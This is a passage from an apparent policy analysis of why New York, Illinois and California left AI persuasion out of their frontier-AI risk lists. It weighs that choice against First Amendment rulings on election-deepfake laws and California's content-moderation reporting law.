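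The bill also covered some harm that passes through another person's decision. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This test was probably written with terrorists in mind, but it would also suit someone whom a chatbot had persuaded to do something dangerous. It would be hard to meet, though not impossible.

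### What the sponsors feared

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025. The first print of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had the same two routes to critical harm. Its test for intervening human actors was looser, requiring only that the developer's activities make the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The March bill also required annual outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but both provisions were gone by June. Neither the March nor the June version mentions persuasion.

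The sponsors' public case for the bill closely followed its two routes. On the day it passed the Senate, Gounardes compared using AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). In a later statement on the New York State Senate website, his office gave bioweapons and "automated criminal activity" as examples of severe risks and linked to California's expert report on frontier AI. It also linked to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which does discuss the manipulation of public opinion. Gounardes used the same two examples in December, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

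In an op-ed he co-wrote to urge Hochul to sign the bill, Bores (2025) likened it to asbestos and lead inspections, a safeguard "few could criticize in good faith". Wanting a bill that few could criticize is a good reason to stick to dangers that hardly anyone disputes, and persuasion would have been a poor fit. But he was defending a finished bill, so the remark does not show how he chose the list. He also named social media as a technology that government had regulated too late.

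In *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the attorney general's "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk.

That discretion would have mattered a great deal if persuasion had been on the list. The June bill barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and let the attorney general seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. With persuasion on the list, New York could have asked a court to block a model for being too persuasive. A First Amendment challenge to such a ban would have been much easier to win than a challenge to SB 53's reporting duties.

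So legal caution is a more plausible motive in New York than in California, though two facts count against it. By June the bill had a severability clause, under which the rest of the law should stand if a court strikes down one part. Such clauses are routine, but this one would have limited the damage if a court had struck down a persuasion clause. New York had also recently shown some willingness to risk a free-speech challenge by passing a law that makes social-media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation.

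I would put more weight on how short the list was. It had only two entries and left out cyberattacks and loss of control, which don't raise free-speech concerns, so the absence of persuasion needs no special explanation. Developers did have to test whether a model could evade control in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, but the list did not include evasion as a way of causing that harm.

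### Shared wording

Bores's list drew partly on SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, which also used the term "critical harm." The list's crime clause, which refers to "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" and to solicitation and aiding, is nearly identical to the one in the April 2025 version of SB 53.

The same language appears in an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. It has the crime clause, and its sentence on intervening human actors closely matches Bores's March version. It also refers to "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives" without defining any of those terms. SB 1047 did define them, so someone evidently pasted in a passage without removing the leftover terms.

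New York's June text is therefore only partly independent evidence. Its drafters inherited a description of danger that already left persuasion out, though they chose what to keep. From the first printed version onward, New York's list had no equivalent of SB 1047's open-ended category. A closed list makes sense in a bill that bans deployment and carries eight-figure penalties, since companies would otherwise have to guess which dangers counted. That reason has nothing to do with speech, but no statement by the sponsors confirms that it was theirs.

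### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill. Her veto threat led to a compromise, and on December 19 she signed the June bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it. New York governors often use this arrangement, called a chapter amendment, to change a bill without vetoing it.

Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and it cleared the second chamber on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after she signed that earlier version, so New York's own list may have been in force for about a week. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

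The New York Legislature's amendment replaced the entire June article. It removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", adopting California's thresholds, single-incident requirement, list of conduct and exclusions.

This reduced the New York act's coverage of persuasion. Under the June definition, soliciting a crime, inciting a riot and causing a suicide could all have counted toward critical harm, but none is on the new list. A model that spread false rumors to crash a company's shares might also have met the June definition if it broke the Penal Law, but the amended act does not count lost share value. These cuts came with California's text, and nothing suggests that the negotiators made them because of speech.

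New York's law differs from California's in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules, and large developers must file disclosure statements and pay for the office's work. Hochul and the legislators departed from California's law where they cared enough to, but they kept its list of dangers.

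New York's drafters did change one passage about catastrophic risks. California's findings give three examples of these risks, but the matching sentence in New York's findings gives none. Because New York's sentence leaves out bioweapons too, persuasion's absence from it isn't evidence of political caution, as its absence from California's examples might be.

Removing the deployment ban also made a persuasion clause easier to defend in court than it would have been in June. If fear of a lawsuit had been the main obstacle to such a clause, the rewrite would have been a good time to reconsider it. But the negotiation was meant to bring New York's law closer to California's, and adding a new category of risk would have moved them further apart.

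Starting in January 2028, the office must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law. That gives New York a regular occasion to revisit the list.

### Illinois adopts the same list

Illinois became the third state with this definition when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald reported that he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The list of conduct in the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches New York's word for word, including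 the phrase "theft by false pretense".

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill had sat idle since April 2025 under the placeholder title "BUSINESS-TECH". The first amendment with the new text appeared on May 11, 2026, and state senator Mary Edly-Allen took over the bill later that month. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, and the House by 110 to 0 on May 27. The 16 days between the new text and the House vote gave legislators little time to rethink a definition that two other states had already adopted.

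Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reported that lawmakers were also trying to set a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of the bill. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI startups, complained that the audit requirement broke with a plan to have "three states all following the same framework". A manipulation clause would have departed further from that framework and put the big developers' support at risk. The wish for matching laws now helps keep persuasion off the list, whatever the original reason for leaving it out.

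None of the reported objections concerned free speech. Kudon worried about the cost of audits and about the law reaching smaller companies as AI spreads. Republicans asked who would be qualified to audit. TechNet, a technology trade group, came closest to a speech argument when it said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", but it was objecting to the lack of national standards. The reported amendments dealt with audits, deadlines, disclosure statements and liability, and none added manipulation to the bill.

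In an analysis written while the bill awaited Pritzker's signature, the law firm Akerman judged compelled speech the most likely ground for a First Amendment challenge, but thought the required reports looked more like facts than opinions. It contrasted them with California's law on social-media moderation, which made companies take positions on what counts as hate speech or misinformation. Nobody seems to dispute, however, that a company should have a policy for preventing catastrophes. The firm concluded that the drafters "appear to have written the bill with an eye toward surviving First Amendment scrutiny".

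This is the most direct support for the legal-risk explanation in any of the three states, but it is a law firm's inference from the text, and Illinois legislators did not write the list. Those legislators may have chosen California's model partly because it seemed likely to survive a court challenge. That would help explain why the list spread, but not why Californians wrote it that way. By Akerman's reasoning, a persuasion clause would have made the reports look much more like those in the social-media law.

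Edly-Allen had meanwhile sponsored a bill that came closer to covering manipulation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* adds a separate "child safety risk" to the same catastrophic-risk list. This is the risk that a chatbot talking with a minor will behave in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, self-harm or severe emotional distress if a human did it. Large chatbot companies would have to publish their assessments of that risk and plans for reducing it.

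The clause has no casualty threshold, so harm to a single child is enough. It also regulates the effects of a chatbot's words and requires public reports, so free-speech concerns did not stop Edly-Allen from proposing such a rule. Protecting children is easier to defend, in court and in an election, than protecting adults from bad arguments. SB 315 has no such clause, but it was one of eight AI bills in a package, and legislators may have preferred to deal with chatbots separately.

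## Court rulings on election deepfake laws in California, Montana and Minnesota

California passed two laws against election deepfakes in September 2024. By the end of August 2025, as legislators were finishing SB 53, a federal judge had ruled against both. If legal advice kept persuasion out of SB 53, these rulings are an obvious possible reason, but the judge ruled against only one of the two laws on First Amendment grounds.

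### A parody and two laws

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr. Reagan, posted a fake campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris and labeled it a parody in the title. In the video, an AI-generated copy of Harris's voice describes her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video on X the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

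Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on September 17. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued within minutes, according to their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

AB 2839 barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing "materially deceptive" election media, meaning digitally created or altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It covered fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of officials or voting machines that were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. The ban began 120 days before any California election, and anyone who received the content could sue for damages. Parodists could avoid liability only by adding a label.

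AB 2655 applied to online platforms with at least a million users in California. These platforms had to let Californians report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the content within 72 hours if it met the law's definition. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could ask a court to enforce these duties. Unlike AB 2839, AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, though it didn't define either word.

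The Harris video did not inspire AB 2655, which dates from February 2024. Bursch, Scruggs and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this date in *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee*, but argue that Newsom's remark sped up the bill. They represent several of the law's challengers, including the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

### The First Amendment rulings against AB 2839

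Judge John A. Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, while the case continued. The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who wanted to share political deepfakes, later joined Kohls as plaintiffs. Mendez ruled for all three on August 29, 2025. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) permanently bars the state from enforcing the law against them.

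Both sides agreed that the law had to pass at least strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. Mendez held that the law was content-based because it applied only to media about candidates, officials and voting, and because it allowed or banned that media depending on whether it was true.

He also found that the law favored one viewpoint, since it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate or reduce trust in an election but not fakes that could do the opposite. For example, it allowed a fake video of a senator rescuing a child from a river but might have prohibited one of the senator walking past the child. The law also discriminated among speakers. Candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves, and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages, while people like Kohls faced stricter rules.

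A persuasion clause could have avoided some of these problems by covering attempts to move public opinion in any direction and applying the same duty to every large developer. Making it neutral about content would have been harder. A clause limited to persuasion about elections or vaccines would single out those subjects, while one covering every subject would also include advertising, teaching and therapy.

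### Knowing falsehoods and tangible harm

California's main defense was that AB 2839 restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and the state argued that damage to electoral integrity was such a harm. The Supreme Court's 2012 ruling in *Alvarez*, on lies about military medals, appeared to allow such laws.

Mendez rejected the argument in 2024. He wrote that the lies *Alvarez* left open to punishment involved harms the law already recognized, such as invasion of privacy, false statements to government officials and the impersonation of an officer. Damage to electoral integrity was not among them. AB 2839 also did not require actual harm, only that harm be "reasonably likely".

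Mendez also wrote that even a law limited to knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm would restrict protected speech, because *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) protects even deliberate lies about the government. This is a broad reading of *Sullivan*, which also lets public officials win damages for defamatory statements about them that the speaker knew were false. He did not repeat the argument in 2025.

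By then California had refined its argument, saying that falsehoods meant to deceive viewers and manipulate voters into changing their votes do cause a harm the law recognizes. Mendez answered that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" is not enough under *Alvarez*. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was injured, and AB 2839 required neither.

Mendez held that bad intent does not by itself remove constitutional protection. Of everything in the two rulings, this would have most worried the drafter of a manipulation clause, because intent is one of the more natural ways to distinguish manipulation from honest argument.

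A clause built on SB 53's thresholds would have been stronger in one respect, because more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is a tangible harm, whereas a candidate's "electoral prospects" are hard to measure. But SB 53 deals with the risk of future deaths, and Mendez criticized AB 2839's attempt to stop speech before it had hurt anyone as "speculative and prophylactic".

### Why a compelling interest was not enough

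Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threatened that interest, so weak evidence did not decide the case. He cited the state's expert, who said that deepfakes can affect how people vote and whether they trust the result. He also cited robocalls that imitated President Biden and urged New Hampshire voters to stay home from the 2024 primary.

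However, Bursch and colleagues note that California's expert conceded in the same litigation that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers was limited. But the state lost even though it persuaded the judge of the danger, so better evidence about AI persuasion might not have saved a clause that restricted speech.

The law failed because it was not the least restrictive way to deal with the problem. In 2024 Mendez called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". People whose reputations suffered could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. The state could also fund education about AI, or rely on fact-checking and replies from other speakers. California's expert answered that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The challengers' expert said that Community Notes, X's system for attaching users' corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok were remedies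 that already worked at scale. Mendez held that the state had not shown that such alternatives would fail.

He also suggested narrower laws. California could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could also allow only candidates who had been harmed to sue. None of these laws would cover a chatbot that slowly changes people's minds about a policy. In September 2025, the judgment offered legislative drafters good advice on banning fake polling dates but almost none on regulating persuasion.

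Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might hurt the candidate with some voters and help with others, so a speaker could not know in advance whether it was illegal. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position.

### Parody and labels

California argued that the law posed little threat to satire because a parody is not presented as an authentic record. That argument was hard to reconcile with the state's 2024 statement that a voter might have thought the Harris video was real. People sometimes mistake satire for news. The fact-checking site Snopes once consulted 15 sources before concluding that a Babylon Bee story, "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg", had no basis in fact.

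A parodist could comply with AB 2839 by labeling the video as manipulated, but Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on a parody "would kill the joke". The label also had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest text in the video, so on Kohls's video it would have covered the whole frame.

The judge became less receptive to labels between the two rulings. In 2024 he said that a sufficiently narrow labeling rule might be constitutional, and he left in force a rule requiring spoken disclosures in audio at the start, at the end and every two minutes. In 2025 he struck that rule down too, because it applied only to candidates' recordings of themselves. He also refused to save the parody label by removing the size requirement. The law would still have required labels on jokes but not on malicious fakes, and he saw no reason to treat jokes as the greater danger.

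This is relevant to SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Requiring disclosure instead of banning speech would have looked safer to a lawyer in October 2024 than at the end of August 2025.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 from the bench on August 5, 2025, relying on Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes him as saying that no part of the law could survive Section 230. He reasoned that removing a post is a publishing function, that labeling one resembles editing, and that the reporting system existed only to support those two duties. He also thought compliance would be nearly impossible, since platforms would have to know what at least 866 candidates, and perhaps hundreds of thousands of elected officials nationwide, had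 or had not said.

Judge Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars enforcement against X Corp. and Rumble but leaves their speech claims open. The state then agreed with Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert not to enforce the law against any provider of an online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Mendez approved the agreement on August 28 in the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025).

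The AB 2655 ruling would have given the drafters of a persuasion clause little reason to worry. Section 230 protects a company from liability for content that someone else provides, and a developer whose own model writes the words would have a harder time claiming that protection.

Bursch and colleagues quote several 2024 committee reports on the bill that warned legislators about the First Amendment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report said it was "safe to say" that the bill would probably face a legal challenge and was arguably vulnerable to one. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's report said that the Constitution protects even false speech and that the remedy for it is more speech. It also relayed a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union that platforms would remove too much content in order to be safe. The lawyers chose these passages to embarrass the state, but the warnings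 are specific and come from several stages of the legislative process.

In 2024, California's committee staff put their First Amendment concerns about a bill in writing, and the Legislature passed it anyway. Losing in court may have made legislators more careful the following year. However, the committee analyses of SB 53 contain no First Amendment warnings, which makes it less likely that legislators discussed a persuasion clause in committee and dropped it on legal grounds.

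### Where the appeals stand

California did not appeal the October 2024 injunction. It appealed the AB 2655 judgment to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025. The state filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026, and the challengers answered on March 11. Both briefs deal only with AB 2655. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no decision from the appeals court.

According to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), California argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no choice about removing illegal deepfakes, so punishing them for failing to do so does not penalize an editorial decision. X's lawyers reply that Section 230 forbids the state from taking that decision away from platforms. California also argues that the law merely requires platforms to obey it. X's lawyers reply that, by this reasoning, Section 230 would never protect anyone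 from a statute.

X's lawyers discuss only Section 230, but Bursch and colleagues also ask the Ninth Circuit to hold that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. If the court throws out the Section 230 judgment, California's promise not to enforce the law ends and the speech claims return. Either way, the AB 2839 ruling, which bears more directly on persuasion, remains a single trial judge's opinion. Other judges may find it convincing but do not have to follow it.

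### What the dates can show

| Date | Election deepfake laws | Frontier AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AB 2655 introduced | SB 1047's list of dangers omits persuasion |
| September 2024 | Newsom signs both laws | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 2, 2024 | Mendez blocks most of AB 2839 | |
| March and April 2025 | | The RAISE Act and SB 53 both have closed lists |
| July 2025 | | SB 53 becomes a transparency bill, and trade groups ask for cuts |
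| August 5, 2025 | Mendez rules against AB 2655 | |
| August 29, 2025 | Mendez rules against AB 2839 | |
| September 5, 2025 | | Wiener makes his final amendments to SB 53 |
| September 19, 2025 | California appeals the AB 2655 ruling | |
| September 29, 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The first ruling came more than seven months after SB 1047's list, too late to have shaped it. General caution about free speech could still have influenced the list. *Alvarez* was already 12 years old, and lawyers would have known even without the deepfake cases that political speech is hard to regulate.

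The timing makes legal risk a better explanation for why SB 1047's open-ended category was dropped. The category was gone by April 2025, six months after Mendez first blocked AB 2839. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the month before that ruling, and his veto would explain the timing equally well.

Wiener's amendments of September 5 came a week after the judgment against AB 2839. Trade groups had objected to the most relevant phrase he cut, "scheme, or course of conduct", in July, before either August ruling, so the timing is weak evidence that the judgment influenced the amendments. At most, the judgment could have discouraged someone from proposing a persuasion clause in the last week of drafting, when a new category of risk was unlikely to be added anyway.

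Newsom showed little fear of appearing to regulate speech. After the August 5 ruling, his spokesperson said his office remained convinced of the need for "commonsense labeling requirements for deep fakes", according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site. Ten days before he signed SB 53, the state was back in court defending AB 2655. This weakens the political-caution explanation, at least for the governor. It weakens the legal explanation less, because an official can believe in a policy and still want to avoid a third court defeat over it.

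Legislators in Vermont did take note of the AB 2839 judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In January 2026, a Senate committee there had a copy (Mendez, 2025) among its papers while it considered a bill on synthetic media in elections. If the ruling had shaped SB 53, one would hope to find similar evidence in that bill's record.

### Montana's law against election deepfakes

Montana, where Republicans control the legislature and the governor's office, passed its own election deepfake law in 2025, after Mendez first blocked California's. Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, call it harsher than California's. They represent the people challenging the law, but the provisions they cite support that claim. California required a speaker to act knowingly and with malice, while Montana required only that the speaker should have known the content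 was a deepfake. Under Montana's law, a candidate could win up to $10,000 without proving damage, and an administrative complaint could lead to civil penalties and, eventually, a felony prosecution.

The law applied in the 60 days before voting began. It covered AI-made media that showed someone saying or doing something that never happened, if the maker meant to injure a candidate or party or "otherwise deceive a voter". It exempted news organizations, platforms that publish advertisements, and satire or parody. Other speakers could avoid liability by including a warning in the exact words the state prescribed.

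The challengers were Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government. They used AI in mailers to add pride flags and pronoun pins to images of candidates whose votes they disliked. In another mailer, a candidate who had voted to raise the gas tax held a pump that spat out dollar bills, with the price listed as an arm and a leg. Three candidates filed complaints.

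Just before the hearing in August 2026, the state's commissioner of political practices conceded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Judge Susan Watters decided the case anyway. On September 16 she barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee, allowing them to run the ads they had planned for the general election, according to Lutey's (2026) *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

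Watters reasoned much as Mendez had. According to AI Challenge Watch's case summary, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint, and that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but had not tailored the law narrowly enough. Citing *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision on how broadly judges may block government policies, she limited the injunction to the plaintiffs, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

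In a similar ruling in January 2026, a third federal judge, Shanlyn Park, struck down Hawaii's law on "materially deceptive" election media because it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). The three rulings make courts' response to this kind of law fairly predictable, at least in the Ninth Circuit, which includes all three states.

Two of the rulings came too late to influence SB 53, and Montana's also came after New York's final amendment. The passage of Montana's law is better evidence of what legislators were thinking. A Republican legislature passed it after Mendez's first ruling, so neither legal risk nor wariness of censorship had ruled out regulating deceptive political media. Opponents could still readily attack the law as censorship. Monforton and Schulman call it the "Digital Censorship Act" throughout their brief, and admit in a footnote that they made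 up the name.

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute helped bring both the Montana and the California cases. In 2025, a legislator considering a new rule on AI and political speech had good reason to expect a lawsuit, possibly on the day the governor signed the bill.

### Minnesota's two deepfake laws

Minnesota banned election deepfakes in 2023. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024, ten days after Kohls had sued California, but the result was different. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld a lower court's denial of Franson's request to block the law while the case continues. She had waited 16 months after the law passed to make the request, and Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that the delay undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay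 in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

Minnesota's law remains in force, but Franson's delay in suing doesn't show that the law is constitutional. A challenger who had sued sooner might have won.

In spring 2026, Minnesota's legislature almost unanimously passed a different kind of deepfake law. It targets "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 from a technology company each time it lets someone use such a tool (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*). Elon Musk is fighting the law. A court has refused to block it, and the dispute is now before the Eighth Circuit.

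The nudification law is easier to defend because the victim and the injury are easier to identify. If a student uses an app to make a nude picture of a classmate, the classmate loses privacy as soon as others see it. Invasion of privacy has long been recognized as a legal injury, and Mendez said it was one of the harms *Alvarez* referred to. An election deepfake might also injure the person it depicts, who can already sue for defamation. But the California and Montana laws were also meant to protect voters from being misled, and it is much harder to show that a particular fake changed a particular vote.

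Counterspeech may also repair most of the damage from a fake speech, because the candidate can release the real one. It does little for the student, whose humiliation does not depend on anyone believing the nude picture is real. And a judge can decide whether an app undresses people without deciding which side of a political argument is true, a decision that Mendez warned in 2024 was especially dangerous to leave to the state.

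Minnesota may still lose. Kosseff describes the law as imposing strict liability, meaning a company can be liable without knowing what a user did. The Eighth Circuit may decide what an AI company has to know before a state can punish it. Also, when a court refuses to block a law early in a case, the challenger can still win later.

A persuasion clause in SB 53 might have fallen on either side of this divide. A clause about chatbots that talk individual users into harming themselves would have covered harm to identifiable victims, while one about chatbots that mislead the electorate would have been much more like AB 2839. The vaccine campaign imagined earlier is hard to place because it has features of both. The 60 dead children are identifiable, but they died because of what their parents came to believe about a matter of public debate.

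### The limits of the comparison

All of these laws restrict or burden someone who wants to distribute content or offer a tool. AB 2839 exposed a parodist to lawsuits from strangers, Montana's law exposed political committees to prosecution, and AB 2655 required platforms to remove users' posts. SB 53 does none of this. If it had covered persuasion, a developer could still have released a model it reported to be unusually good at changing voters' minds, provided it described the risk honestly and followed its own safety framework. Mendez's objections to banning speech would not have applied directly to such a report.

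His objections to the parody label are more relevant to the frontier AI laws, because the label, like a safety report, was speech the state required. He held that even a factual disclosure must pass strict scrutiny if the speech is noncommercial. For that rule he cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a September 2024 Ninth Circuit decision about a California law that made social media companies report to the state on how they moderate content.

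## The ruling against California's content-moderation reports

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned Assembly Bill 587, which California enacted in September 2022. The law resembles SB 53 more than the deepfake laws do, because it required reports and did not stop anyone from posting. Its author, Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, called it "a pure transparency measure" in *Author of AB 587 Statement on Twitter’s Legal Challenge* (2023) and stressed that it did not require any specific moderation policy. Scott Wiener later presented SB 53 as a transparency bill too.

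### What companies had to report

AB 587 required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service publicly and send the state attorney general a report twice a year.

In the report, a company had to say whether its terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference, and include any definitions it had. Legislators later added the distribution of controlled substances. The company also had to describe any policies on these categories and count the posts it had flagged in each one. It had to report how many posts it removed or demoted, how many times people viewed them before it acted, and how often users appealed and won. A company that left out or misstated required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

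X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023, and Judge William Shubb refused to block the law that December. He applied the Zauderer test, a lenient standard for factual commercial disclosures. He reasoned that companies only had to identify policies they already had, and that a report does not become controversial just because its subject is. He acknowledged that the reports did not fit easily into the usual definition of commercial speech, but he followed two federal appeals courts that had applied the same test to disclosure laws in Texas and Florida.

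### Why the reports were not commercial speech

Three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously reversed Shubb on September 4, 2024. Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. wrote the opinion, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024).

X had challenged the law on its face, meaning for every company it covered. Courts usually discourage such challenges, but the panel allowed this one because the reports would make every company reveal its opinion on contentious questions, even if only by saying that it had chosen not to define hate speech.

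The panel then asked whether the reports were commercial speech. They plainly did not propose a transaction, but the Ninth Circuit had sometimes treated targeted solicitations, contract negotiations and warnings in shops as commercial speech because they tell a customer the terms of a possible deal. Smith thought the reports were different because they would express a view about the terms, namely whether the company believed that certain kinds of speech should be defined and forbidden.

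He also applied three factors that the Supreme Court set out in 1983 for close cases: whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The reports failed at least two, because they were not advertisements and companies had no economic reason to write them.

The ruling's most important step was to separate a company's policies from its opinions about them. Smith accepted that existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but AB 587 made a company restate its practices in words the state had chosen. A platform might remove "targeted abuse" and have no rule that mentions hate speech. To complete the report, it would have to decide whether its abuse rule is a hate-speech rule, and people disagree bitterly about where hate speech begins. Smith's examples included whether a post quoting rhetoric from campus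 protests is hate speech and whether a post about election fraud is misinformation.

California replied that the law only made a product more transparent. Smith asked, "Transparency into what?" He also found it insufficient that customers might find the information useful. By that logic, he wrote, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations, since some users would want to know whether its content was skewed.

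This reasoning is convincing for the definitions but less so for the numbers. A count of removed posts looks like a fact, and the panel did not separately explain why it should be treated as an opinion. It blocked the counts because the law sorted them into the same disputed categories. Sorting posts takes judgment, but a company that had already labeled a post as harassment for its own purposes would only have been reporting that it had done so.

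### What the panel left standing

After deciding that the reports were noncommercial speech, the panel applied strict scrutiny because California did not dispute that the requirement was content-based. Smith distinguished the Texas and Florida laws that Shubb had relied on because they made platforms disclose how they moderated content in general, not how they moderated particular controversial subjects.

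California did not argue that AB 587 could pass strict scrutiny, so that part of the opinion is short. The state said its goal was to help people decide where to get their news. Smith wrote that a company could inform readers by saying whether it moderated certain categories of content, without defining them, or by releasing a sample of removed posts without explaining why it had removed them. These examples showed that California could have asked for less, but he added in a footnote that he was not promising that such laws would be constitutional.

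| What AB 587 required | Result in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|
| Posting terms of service publicly | X did not appeal |
| Sending the state the current terms and any changes | Not decided |
| Describing automated moderation, responses to user complaints and ways of enforcing the terms | Not decided |
| Saying whether and how the terms define the six categories | Probably unconstitutional |
| Describing existing policies on those categories | Probably unconstitutional |
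| Counting flagged and removed posts in each category | Probably unconstitutional |

A drafter could infer from this that a state has a better chance in court if it asks a company to report its practices rather than its opinions. But the panel did not formally approve any part of the report.

The judges sent the case back for Shubb to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without the blocked parts, but the parties settled instead. On February 24, 2025, they filed an agreement that key parts of AB 587 violated the First Amendment, according to *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute* (Chase Smith, 2025). They also agreed to a permanent injunction against enforcing those parts, according to *California Finally Abandons Facets of Flawed Social-Media Mandate* (2025), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute.

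California gave up defending these provisions more than four months before Wiener added publishing duties to SB 53 that July. A lawyer advising him at the time could have relied on the Ninth Circuit's ruling to predict how the court would treat a report on disinformation.

### When a risk assessment becomes an opinion

The same three judges had decided a similar case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), 19 days before *X Corp.* NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had challenged the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law meant to protect children online. Smith wrote this opinion too, and it is in some ways more relevant to SB 53 than *X Corp.* is, because the 2022 law required companies to assess risks and reduce them.

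Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a company had to write a "Data Protection Impact Assessment". The assessment had to address eight questions listed in the law, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The company then had to make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate any risks it found before children gained access. The attorney general could demand copies.

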